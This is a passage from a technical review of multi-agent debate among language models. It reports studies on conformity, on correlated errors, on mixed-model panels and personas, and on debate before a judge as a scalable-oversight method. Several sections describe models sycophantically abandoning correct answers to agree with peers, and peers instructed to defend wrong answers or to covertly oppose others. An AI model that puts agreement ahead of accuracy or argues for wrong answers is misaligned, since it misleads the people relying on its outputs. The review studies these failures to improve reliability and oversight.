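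The experiment measured perceived usefulness, not the number of errors a report contains or helps to remove, and an author may dislike a correct criticism. The papers were also finished, and feedback on an early draft might have a different purpose. Because the reports all had the same length, a debate system could not get credit for finding more problems than fit into the template.

Relying on a model judge would have led to the opposite conclusion. Havranek and Irsova also had three AI judges rank the reports. Gemini, the only judge from a model family that had written none of them, ranked paper-workshop first. Authors and AI judges disagreed even more about the reports that human referees had written for the journals. Authors who remembered their referee report usually ranked it first and never last, while the AI judges almost always ranked it last.

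## Why debating models spread errors as well as corrections

Debate usually did no better than a vote on the models' first answers, even though the debaters could see each other's reasoning. One explanation is that debaters pick up wrong answers from each other as readily as right ones.

### Why average accuracy can stay the same

Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of debate in which corrections and losses cancel out on average. Each copy starts with a list of positive numbers α₁, …, α_K, one for each possible answer, which work like votes already counted. The first number belongs to the right answer. To produce an answer, the copy draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1) with these numbers as its parameters. It then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over both draws, the chance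 of the right answer is

p = α₁ / (α₁ + … + α_K)

This is the copy's belief in the right answer. In an exchange, the copy adds 1 to an answer's number in its list each time it receives that answer.

Suppose that there are two possible answers and a copy's numbers are 3 for the right one and 2 for the wrong one, a belief of 60 percent. It receives one peer's answer, which is also right 60 percent of the time. A right answer changes the numbers to 4 and 2, a belief of 66.7 percent. A wrong answer changes them to 3 and 3, a belief of 50 percent. The average is

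0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 50% = 60%

The same thing happens with any starting numbers. If they add up to S, and the copy receives n answers that are each right with probability p, its expected belief after the exchange is (pS + pn)/(S + n), which equals p. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. A single debate can move towards the right answer or away from it, but more rounds don't change the average across debates.

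The sum S controls how far a belief moves. A copy with the numbers 30 and 20 also has a belief of 60 percent, but one peer's answer moves it only to 60.8 or 58.8 percent. A copy that changes its answer easily therefore has the same expected accuracy as one that hardly ever does.

Debate can make the final vote less accurate even if individual accuracy stays the same. Suppose five copies of a model each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60 percent chance of answering correctly. Each copy then sees all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching weight for each answer. The copies now all have the same chance of being right, between 30 and 80 percent depending on how many of the five answers were right. That chance still averages 60 percent, but the accuracy of a majority vote falls from about 68 to 67 percent, because the copies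 are now more likely to be right or wrong together.

### Where the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the answers a copy receives are right as often, on average, as its own. This holds for identical copies in a fully connected debate, but a more accurate peer would raise a copy's expected belief in the correct answer. The proof also doesn't cover a ring, where copies receive different answers and their beliefs can diverge. Still, Choi and colleagues found that accuracy in their sparse debates roughly followed the same pattern.

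The model also counts each answer as one vote, regardless of the argument given for it. This assumption fails when copies can check the arguments, because right answers then count for more than wrong ones. On the costume question, a copy that answered Yates might see the argument that each ceremony honours the previous year's films. It can check this rule against other ceremonies, and an argument that ignores the rule will fail the same check.

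Suppose that the copy with the numbers 3 and 2 always counts a right answer but rejects half of the wrong ones. Its expected belief rises from 60 to 62 percent. In general, if a copy counts right answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b, one peer's answer changes its expected belief by

p(1 − p)(a − b) / (S + 1)

Debate makes individual copies more accurate only if correct arguments are more persuasive than errors (a > b). If fluent errors are more persuasive, b is greater than a and accuracy falls. A similar condition determines whether a check on an agent's steps is useful.

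Choi and colleagues compared the model of debate with real debates by tracking the average accuracy of five copies of a language model. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy changed by about one point or less between the first and fifth exchanges on four of the five multiple-choice tests. On the other, formal logic, it fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent. These figures leave out the effect of the first exchange, which was large on calculation tasks. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 87.1 percent for answers written alone to 77.4 percent after one exchange. The model of debate therefore fits most of the multiple-choice results but does not account for the drop on calculation tasks. Some of that drop may come from the limit on reply length.

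The researchers also tried to make right answers count for more. In one version, a program with access to the answer key froze any copy that gave the right answer. After five exchanges, Qwen averaged 82.9 percent across the seven benchmarks, compared with 76.9 percent for a vote with no exchange. This method requires knowing the answers already, and it overstates what debate could achieve, because even a copy that guessed at random would collect right answers if the program froze every lucky guess. The two practical versions, which favoured the majority's answer instead, did not beat the vote.

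### Peer influence and second attempts

*The Cost of Consensus* separates peer influence from the effect of a second attempt by comparing debate with two controls. In one, copies of a model revise their answers alone, and in the other, they receive solutions to unrelated problems. On one test, MMLU-Hard, which has 100 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics and accounting, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.3 percent with one answer and 66.7 percent when ten copies revised alone and then voted. It scored 65.0 percent when the copies received unrelated solutions, but only 60.7 percent when they debated.

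The table shows results for three models on this test and on GSM-Hard, the arithmetic test with unusual numbers. Recovery and corruption rates cover individual answers in the last round of debate. All figures are percentages.

| Test and model | Recovery | Corruption | Average copy, debating / alone | Vote, debating / alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 6.9 | 56.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 61.0 |
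| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 10.9 | 36.9 / 32.2 | 39.3 / 41.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 10.7 | 70.0 | 14.4 / 37.3 | 20.7 / 48.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.9 | 12.9 | 59.9 / 62.2 | 60.7 / 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8 | 21.4 | 43.8 / 42.4 | 45.0 / 47.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 17.7 | 14.8 | 59.0 / 63.5 | 62.0 / 65.3 |

Ministral did worst, losing 70 percent of its right answers on GSM-Hard in one round. In 100 of its 300 attempts at these problems, revising alone produced the right answer and debate did not. In 56 of those 100 attempts, most of the model's ten copies had the right answer before the debate.

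Qwen's recovery rate was higher than its corruption rate on both tests, yet debate still did worse than revising alone. The last two columns help explain why. On GSM-Hard, copies of Qwen and Llama were more accurate on average after debating than after revising alone, but their vote was less accurate. Debate also made the copies agree more. On average, 83.5 percent of the Qwen copies gave the most common answer after debating, compared with 73.0 percent after revising alone.

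Voting gains less when copies make the same mistakes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, express this as an effective number of independent answers. If N answers have an average correlation of ρ, that number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten answers with a correlation of 0.5 reduce error less than two independent answers do. This comparison is exact for averages of numerical estimates but only a rough guide for votes.

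Models also lose some right answers because they answer a second time. On GSM-Hard, Qwen lost 6.2 percent of its right answers when it revised alone, almost as many as when it debated.

The six-point gap between revising alone and debate on MMLU-Hard is uncertain. In three runs of the same 100 questions, revising alone led by 5 points, trailed by 1 and led by 14. At a higher temperature, debate scored 61.7 percent and revising alone scored 60.0, a difference that chance could easily explain.

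The reasoning model Qwen3-8B gained from debate on MMLU-Hard. The accuracy of its vote rose from 86 percent before the discussion to 90 percent after it, compared with 87 percent after revising alone. In the first exchange, 3.3 percent of all answers changed from wrong to right and only 0.6 percent from right to wrong. We would expect this if the model could check its peers' arguments, but debate's lead over revising alone was three questions out of 100, which is weak evidence. On GSM-Hard, debate lowered the accuracy of the same model's vote from 73 to 72 percent.

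### How a majority changes answers

Researchers call these losses conformity when a model moves towards the group's answer, or sycophancy when it puts agreeing with someone ahead of being accurate. *The Cost of Consensus* attributes sycophancy largely to training on human feedback, which tends to reward agreeable responses.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared the accuracy of votes before and after debate in ten groups of three agents. The groups used different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. It fell in seven groups on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. The accuracy of the group with three copies of Mistral fell from 33.6 to 24.4 percent on MMLU but rose from 43.6 to 46.4 percent on GSM8K.

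Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error. Choi and colleagues' debates did worst on calculation, which is evidence against one possible explanation of the contrast, that debate works better on maths because arguments are easier to check. Wynn and colleagues report that agents often abandoned right answers in response to other agents' reasoning. They prompted each agent for "an updated answer", which may have encouraged changes.

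According to Wynn and colleagues' summary, *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that agents disagree less as a debate goes on, and that this decline in disagreement correlates with falling accuracy. The correlation alone doesn't show that agreement caused the errors.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, in which four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model then received answers from six simulated peers, without reasons, and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The corruption rate (right answers changed to wrong ones) rose from 15.6 percent in the baseline to 62.9 percent when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. The recovery rate (wrong answers changed to right ones) rose from 32.7 percent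 in the baseline to 51.5 percent when all six were right.

Wrong peers therefore raised corruption by 47 points, while right peers raised recovery by only 19. But the baseline already favoured the right answer, which had three supporters while no other option had more than one, so unanimous right peers had less room to help. With unanimous peers, the two rates were much closer, at 62.9 and 51.5 percent. The questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder, and an answer without reasons doesn't help solve them.

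Individual models varied widely around these averages. Qwen2.5-7B almost always adopted the answer the six peers agreed on. It gave up 95.5 percent of its right answers when the peers were wrong and corrected 98.2 percent of its wrong answers when the peers were right. Gemma 2 9B gave up 18.4 percent of its right answers and corrected 5.0 percent of its wrong ones.

Wrong peers can also harm a vote by leading models that were already wrong to agree on the same wrong answer. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models that had started with a wrong answer switched to it 56.8 percent of the time. A right answer with minority support can win a vote when the wrong answers are scattered, but it loses that advantage as they converge.

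Some changes had little to do with the peers' answers. The models revised 25.3 percent of their answers even when all six peer responses expressed only uncertainty.

A single peer can have a large effect if it gives an explanation. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) gave models a disagreeing peer's label and reasons on three text classification tasks. They scored how far each model moved away from its original label on a scale from 0 to 1, and most pairs of larger models scored above 0.5. A model could be consistent when working alone and still be swayed by a peer. Gemma 3 27B gave 99.95 percent of texts the same label in all ten attempts at a sarcasm task, yet its average shift was 0.89. The scores measure influence, so they don't show whether the new labels were more accurate.

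*Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) examined the internal activations of four models as they dropped their original answer and adopted that of a unanimous majority. In all four, some activations still represented the fact on which the original answer had depended. So even when every model in a debate gives the same final answer, some can still represent evidence against it.

### Committees that argue but keep their answers

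*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) seems to find the opposite of conformity. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Some committees used only GPT-5.6 models, and others combined GPT-5.6 Terra with the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each reply, a member was told to be friendly, told to be hostile, or given no instruction about tone.

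Tone strongly affected how much agreement the members expressed. They reported strong agreement with a peer in 71 to 96 percent of friendly replies but only 10 to 19 percent of hostile ones. Their own answers hardly changed, and members ended with the option they started with in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons, depending on the committee. When Qian secretly instructed some members to oppose their peer's central claim, the peers changed their option 7.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent without the instruction.

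Qian did not measure accuracy, because these questions have no right answers. A change of position therefore does not count as a correction or an error, and keeping the same option is not evidence of sound judgement.

Part of the conflict with the conformity results arises because the studies count different things. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that copies of Qwen2.5-7B adopted the majority's answer from the previous round in up to 85.5 percent of cases. But the measure seems to include copies that already held that answer, so a group can score high on conformity even if its members rarely switch. In the last round on MMLU-Hard, for example, 97.4 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers matched the majority's, although only 2.2 percent had changed.

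The experiments also put different amounts of pressure on the models. Qu and colleagues tested unanimous opposition from six peers, and Laustsen and colleagues looked only at pairs that disagreed. Qian's members had one or two peers and mostly agreed with them unless told to be hostile. Most of the evidence for strong conformity also comes from older or smaller models that did not reason before answering, whereas all of Qian's members reasoned first.

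Including a model's earlier answer in the prompt can also make the model less likely to change that answer. In Qian's tests, Qwen3.8-27B's probability of choosing its initial option rose from 45.9 to 93.0 percent when the discussion included its stated answer. Ni found that Qwen3.5-4B switched to the majority's answer on 8 percent of questions when its earlier answer was in the prompt and on 89 percent when it was not. The presence of the earlier answer can't be the whole explanation, because Qu and colleagues also kept the first answer in the prompt and their models still often switched. No experiment has yet varied all these conditions together.

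Members did sometimes switch options in response to an argument. When a member reported strong agreement with a peer who had just disagreed with it, the member switched in 55 to 100 percent of cases across committee types, though each type had only 16 to 20 such cases. In one example, the peer pointed out the usual reading of the survey question, which the member's own reasoning had missed. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools so that they have something new to tell each other, but did not test this.

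### Remedies within a debate

Nguyen and colleagues compared several ways of changing what agents receive. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 49.9 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 68.5 |
| Plain debate | 52.9 | 54.3 | 72.2 | 68.9 |
| Debate with uncertainty scores | 51.5 | 54.6 | 73.3 | 69.4 |
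| Debate with only the most confident half of messages | 52.0 | 58.0 | 71.5 | 61.4 |
| Debate that keeps disagreeing messages | 55.9 | 64.0 | 74.4 | 71.1 |

Hiding agents' confidence from one another probably makes little difference to accuracy. Showing agents an uncertainty score for each message, calculated from the model's token probabilities, changed average accuracy by between −1.4 and +1.1 points. Confidence that models state in words may be even less useful. In *The Cost of Consensus*, models stated a confidence of exactly 100 for 78 to 96 percent of first-round answers, and stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy.

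Filtering messages by confidence is riskier. Keeping only the most confident half of messages helped one of the four models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points compared with plain debate. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) warns that such filtering can make conformity worse because the confidence measures are unreliable.

Keeping minority answers gave the best results in the table. In this method, a separate model call picks the messages that differ most from each other and from the majority, and the agents receive them unchanged, along with uncertainty scores and the result of the last vote. It beat majority voting by 1.1 to 5.9 points on average, but it needs more calls, so a larger vote might have closed some of the gap. The low baselines are another reason for caution. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 36.0 percent on GSM8K with one answer, whereas Mirzaei measured 70.1 percent for a Qwen2.5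 model of the same size. Some of the apparent gain may come from repairing answers that the scoring program could not read.

A minority answer is often wrong, especially when the model is accurate. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that existing methods can't distinguish a debate that is exposing an error from one that is suppressing a correct minority. Preserving disagreement is most useful when something outside the debate, such as a calculator or a test, can settle it.

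Prompts that ask models to think more reduce both good and bad changes to their answers. In tests by Qu and colleagues, models gave up 63.9 percent of their right answers when their peers all agreed on a wrong one. Telling the models to think step by step lowered this to 36.5 percent, but they also accepted fewer corrections. Asking them to reconsider after seeing the peers' answers lowered it to 41.2 percent, but also reduced the share of wrong answers they corrected when the peers all agreed on the right one, from 52.7 to 33.4 percent. Whether such a prompt helps therefore depends on how often the peers are right.

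Some changes to the procedure require no extra resources. Given Ni's result, each agent's prompt should include its own earlier answer. Labels such as "team leader" are best left out, because Qu and colleagues found that models followed labelled peers more often, whether those peers were right or wrong. Speaking order matters in debates where agents take turns. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer at most 17 percent of the time when it spoke first, but 24 to 62 percent when it spoke last. Shuffling the order or having all agents answer at once would prevent the same agent from always speaking last.

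Showing each agent fewer messages reduces token use but does not prevent conformity. On MMLU-Hard, copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.7 percent whether each received two peers' answers or nine, and receiving two used less than half as many tokens.

Running fewer rounds also saves compute and sometimes limits the damage. When groups of ten copies of Qwen2.5-32B debated GSM-Hard problems, the third and last round changed no group's answer. But stopping early can't undo the harm from the first exchange. The accuracy of Ministral's vote on the same test fell from 27.7 to 18.3 percent after one exchange and recovered only to 20.7 percent after the next.

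## Choosing which models debate

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and, as the previous experiments showed, often abandon right answers during debate. Developers train their models on different data and in different ways, so a panel of models from different developers should make more varied mistakes, and at least one member should have the right answer more often. But the members are rarely equally good, and the strongest might do just as well alone.

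### The case for mixing

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) criticise ordinary debate but support mixed panels of models. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*), they tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. In at most 20 percent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, each method beat a single model told to think step by step.

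In the next test, the only change was that the program picked GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random each time an agent had to reply. With the protocol of Du and colleagues, this mixed debate averaged 76.7 percent across the benchmarks, compared with 74.3 percent for debate among copies of GPT-4o-mini and 69.9 percent for debate among copies of Llama.

Zhang and colleagues compare mixed debate with the average score of the two models, which makes the gain look larger than it is. With step-by-step reasoning and no debate, the two models averaged 72.5 percent, but GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 77.0 percent, slightly more than the mixed debate.

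A second test gives stronger support for mixing models. When the debaters were also told to think step by step, mixed debate averaged 82.1 percent on the seven benchmarks where voting is possible. Debate among copies of GPT-4o-mini averaged 80.5 percent, and a majority vote over GPT-4o-mini's own answers averaged 80.4 percent. Mixed debate beat majority voting with either of its member models on six of the seven benchmarks. It scored higher than same-model debate on all five general knowledge benchmarks, but about the same on the two maths benchmarks.

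The test doesn't include a vote that combines both models' answers without debate, so it can't show whether the improvement came from the discussion or just from having a second model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi groups such mixed votes with repeated sampling, because no model receives another's answer.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Different models make the same errors more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13 percent by chance.

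Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A developer who picks the most accurate models for a panel will therefore tend to get models that make similar mistakes.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) traced some of this agreement to flawed test questions. It examined 160 exam questions that all 37 of its models apparently got wrong. If an answer key is wrong, the most accurate models will often agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

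*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models used as judges. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges by the formula for effective votes given earlier. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel's 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, though the panel still beat every individual judge. Adding more judges would not help much, because the equivalent number of independent judges cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about three at a correlation of 0.34. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) similarly finds that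 even a very large committee still makes errors when its members' errors are correlated.

A vote among models can't be right if every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens across 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a competition maths benchmark, every model failed on the same 5.2 percent of the problems. The best single model solved 83.6 percent, so a perfect method of choosing among the 67 answers would have gained 11.2 percentage points. But it is hard to know which model to trust on each problem. On a mix of easier benchmarks, Chen tried four programs that picked a model for each question, and none reliably beat always using the best single model.

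Multiple-choice tests can make models look more complementary than they would be in open-ended work, because some model in a large group is likely to guess the right option. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, every model failed the same ten.

### What a stronger peer adds

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, tested whether mixed panels reach new answers together or mostly pass on what their best member already had. Each panel had three members, which answered separately and then revised their answers over four exchanges. A mixed panel had two copies of one model, the receiver, and one copy of a different model, the peer. The control panels had three copies of the receiver or three copies of the peer.

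The researchers call each combination of receiver, peer and test a direction. Their main analysis covered nine directions on two maths tests, GSM8K and MATH-hard, a set of 262 difficult competition problems. They measured three things:

- **Advantage:** the peer's accuracy minus the receiver's, when each answers before any exchange.
- **Reception:** how often a receiver that started wrong became right after one exchange, when the peer had started right.
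- **Gain:** the change in the receivers' accuracy after one exchange, minus the change when three copies of the receiver debated.

| Receiver | Peer | Test | Advantage (points) | Reception (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-hard | −9.7 | 14.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | −4.8 | 36.9 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | MATH-hard | −3.5 | 32.5 | −0.1 |
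| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MATH-hard | +3.5 | 83.3 | +4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-hard | +4.3 | 83.1 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | +4.8 | 78.5 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-hard | +14.7 | 63.0 | +11.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | +23.3 | 17.9 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-hard | +36.0 | 71.0 | +28.2 |

The gain averaged 0.5 points in the three directions with a weaker peer and 9.6 points in the six with a stronger one. Being different was not enough to make a peer useful. The results roughly follow

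gain ≈ κ × advantage × reception

where a negative advantage counts as zero and κ is a fitted constant of about 1.09. The fitted line also adds about 0.6 points. A good peer helps little if the receivers rarely adopt its answers. Gemma 2 2B had the second-largest advantage in the table, but Llama 3.2 1B took up its right answers only 17.9 percent of the time.

To check the formula, the researchers paired Qwen2.5-7B with two more peers on MATH-hard. Gemma 3 12B was 9.1 points better than Qwen and raised the receivers' accuracy by 7.9 points. GPT-OSS-120B was 21.5 points better and raised it by 16.9. Reception was about the same with both peers, at 62 and 60 percent. The researchers then used the formula to predict the gain from each peer, using the reception measured with the other. It gave 6.6 points for Gemma and 15.1 for GPT-OSS. Both predictions were slightly low but accounted for most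 of the difference between the two peers' gains.

Gemma's 7.9-point gain came from receivers changing more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Before the exchange, only the peer was right in 16.5 percent of cases. The receivers became right in 62.2 percent of these, which added 10.2 points. Only the receiver was right in another 7.5 percent of cases. The receivers became wrong in 31.4 percent of these, which subtracted 2.4 points.

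The researchers warn that the formula fits closely partly because of how its terms are measured. Suppose the peer is right on every question the receiver gets right, plus 15 more out of every hundred. Its advantage is then 15 points, and the receiver can learn from it on those same 15 questions. If reception is 60 percent, the receiver corrects nine answers per hundred, and multiplying advantage by reception just counts those nine again. Reception and gain also both depend on the same answers given after the exchange.

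The Llama 3.2 1B direction, which used only 100 questions, makes reception look more important than the other data suggest. Across all nine directions, the formula explains 99.5 percent of the variation in gains, while the peer's advantage alone explains 77.6 percent. Without the Llama 3.2 1B direction, advantage alone explains 99.3 percent. A developer would also have to run a trial debate to measure reception, and that trial would show the gain directly, so the formula is most useful for estimating the effect of replacing one peer with another.

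Nilayam and colleagues also tested a weaker peer outside maths, on 300 questions from MuSiQue, each of which requires several linked facts. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B debated with Qwen2.5-7B, which was 10.8 points less accurate. Reception was high, at 62.5 percent. But Qwen raised the receivers' recovery rate by 9.7 points and their corruption rate by 9.3, and these effects almost cancelled out, leaving a net gain of 1.2 points (95 percent interval −2.6 to 5.0). This was a single run with one pair of models, and no experiment has tested the formula with a stronger peer on such questions.

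A peer told to defend wrong answers can erase the gain. With GPT-OSS in that role, Qwen scored 6.2 points lower than when copies of Qwen debated only each other.

### The strongest member alone

A developer who can put a strong model in a panel can usually also call it alone. In the five panels for which Nilayam and colleagues had the necessary data, the majority was never more accurate than the peer was inside the same panel, even when each was judged by its best round. At least one member had the right answer 4.7 to 23 percentage points more often than the majority did, so the panels often failed to settle on a right answer that was available to them.

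When one member was much stronger than the others, the panel scored far lower than that model did when debating only its own copies. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B and one of GPT-OSS reached at most 72.8 percent, while GPT-OSS with its own copies reached 81.1 percent. When the members were close in ability, the panel did slightly better than the stronger model with its own copies. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together reached 82.5 or 82.7 percent, depending on which model had two places, compared with 81.6 percent for Gemini with its own copies. That lead is only about one point, and the researchers picked the best rounds after seeing the scores.

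In nine directions with a stronger peer, including the later tests, the full debate also used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as one answer from that peer. Even the best round of the debate beat that single answer in only three of the nine. The researchers did not test repeated sampling from the stronger model, which could have been even harder to beat.

Other experiments found the same problem in groups of unequal models. Chen tried every combination of three models from a group of 15. On average, the three models' majority vote was 10 points less accurate than the best member on a difficult exam benchmark and 2 points less accurate on a mix of easier benchmarks. This happens because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. In *M3MAD-Bench*, most debates that mixed models scored between the worst and the best same-model debates.

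Discussion does not reliably solve this problem, even when the models are told which of them is the expert. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) asked teams of four agents to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire. One agent received expert information about every item. The teams' rankings were worse than the expert's, and telling the other agents which one was the expert helped only a little. Larger teams did worse. The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised between expert and inexpert views.

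On five harder benchmarks, the same study's mixed teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of their expert. On these benchmarks, though, "expert" meant whichever model did best on each problem, and no single model could match that across a whole benchmark. The figures don't show how the teams compared with always using their best model.

### Panels that beat their best member

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debates among different weak and mid-level models beat a single answer from the team's best member by at least 10 points in 19 combinations of team and task. In those cases, debate improved on the best member by 13.5 points on average, but a vote over the same models' separate answers improved on it by 16.4. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4 percent, and a vote over nine answers from the same three models averaged 89.4.

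A fairer test takes as many answers from the best single model as from the whole panel. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model. The different models were 2.7 points more accurate on average, and they led in all 60 ways of splitting the data. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model. On competition maths, where the different models' errors were more correlated, their lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

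Debate may be more accurate than a plain vote on harder questions. *ARMOR-MAD* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) compared the two methods, using GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus for both. Debate scored 63.5 percent on the hardest competition maths problems, and the vote scored 50.5 percent. Debate also won on MMLU-Pro, the harder of two exam benchmarks, but lost by 3 to 4 points on GSM8K and the easier exam. The vote used only three answers, while the debate could use several times as many calls, so more computation might explain debate's wins. GPT-4o-mini was the only model tested alone, so the debate was not compared with the best model on the panel.

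Mixing models therefore looks most useful when they are about equally accurate on the task and tend to get different questions wrong. A developer can check both conditions by testing every candidate on the same sample of questions. If one model is clearly better, it makes sense to use that model alone and use any extra computation to have it answer each question several times. If several are close, a vote among them takes less computation than a debate and has usually worked at least as well.

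### Roles and personas

Assigning roles to copies of one model is an easier way to try to add variety to a debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* gave debaters unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and chose sets of personas that differed from one another as much as possible. Compared with plain debate, the personas lowered average accuracy by 2.7 points on GSM8K and 4.4 points on CommonsenseQA.

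Sets of three nearly identical personas lowered scores by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, even more than varied sets did, so variety was not the cause of the loss. The loss tended to be smaller for more capable models, so it may not apply to frontier ones. Giving the copies different temperatures made almost no difference.

Nilayam and colleagues found that giving copies of a model different prompts can make it more likely that at least one starts with the right answer, without making the majority answer more accurate. They told one copy of Gemma 3 12B to be careful, another to be critical and the third to be concise, and gave each a different temperature. At least one copy started with the right answer on 70.0 percent of the MATH-hard problems, compared with 67.8 percent for identical copies. But the majority answer was right on at most 63.7 percent of the problems, compared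 with 67.9 percent for identical copies.

Some role-based methods do better, though their other features may be responsible. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, AgentVerse scored 85.6 percent on HumanEval's programming tasks with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 78.1 percent for the model alone. AgentVerse recruits agents with different expertise, but it also runs the program they write and gives them the results. In Niu and Zhang's tests, copies of GPT-4o-mini with different reasoning styles beat a single answer by 16 points on the hardest maths problems but scored 15.5 points lower on MMLU.

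A model's accuracy when working alone also doesn't show how well it will perform in a particular role. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) tested Claude and Pixtral on questions about photographs. Pixtral did better when each model worked alone, but Claude did better when a single model played both opposing debaters and the moderator. With a different debate method, Pixtral did better again. Developers who want to use roles should therefore test each model in its intended role, using the intended debate method.

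## Debate in front of a judge

In the debates described so far, the models were peers and a vote usually settled the result. In another kind of debate, two models defend opposing answers assigned to them, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and decides. The judge could not reliably settle the question alone, so researchers measure the judge's accuracy instead of the debaters'. They treat the procedure as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work too hard for the supervisor to check directly.

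On the costume question, the model defending Yates might argue that sixteen years before 2016 is 2000, and that Yates won for a film released in 2000. The model defending Hemming could reply that Yates received the award in March 2001, fifteen years before DiCaprio's. A judge who knows nothing about the awards then only has to check one date.

### Why refuting a lie should be easier than sustaining it

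*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true, useful information. Only one agent can win, so each gains by exposing the other's false statements. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because the opponent needs to find only one flaw in the liar's statements that the judge can recognise. If this claim holds, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments, honesty is the best strategy for both agents.

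Debate can also reduce a large check to a small one. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below a million. The judge can't count them, but Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. After about 20 such splits, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

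If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks a proposed answer can decide questions in NP, which is probably a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues offer this result as an analogy because the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

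"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, with a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two competing agents chose the pixels. The agents could not lie about a pixel's value.

### When only the debaters can read the text

The best-known positive results come from reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and short quotations that software has checked against the text. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser defends an answer assigned at random, which is wrong half the time.

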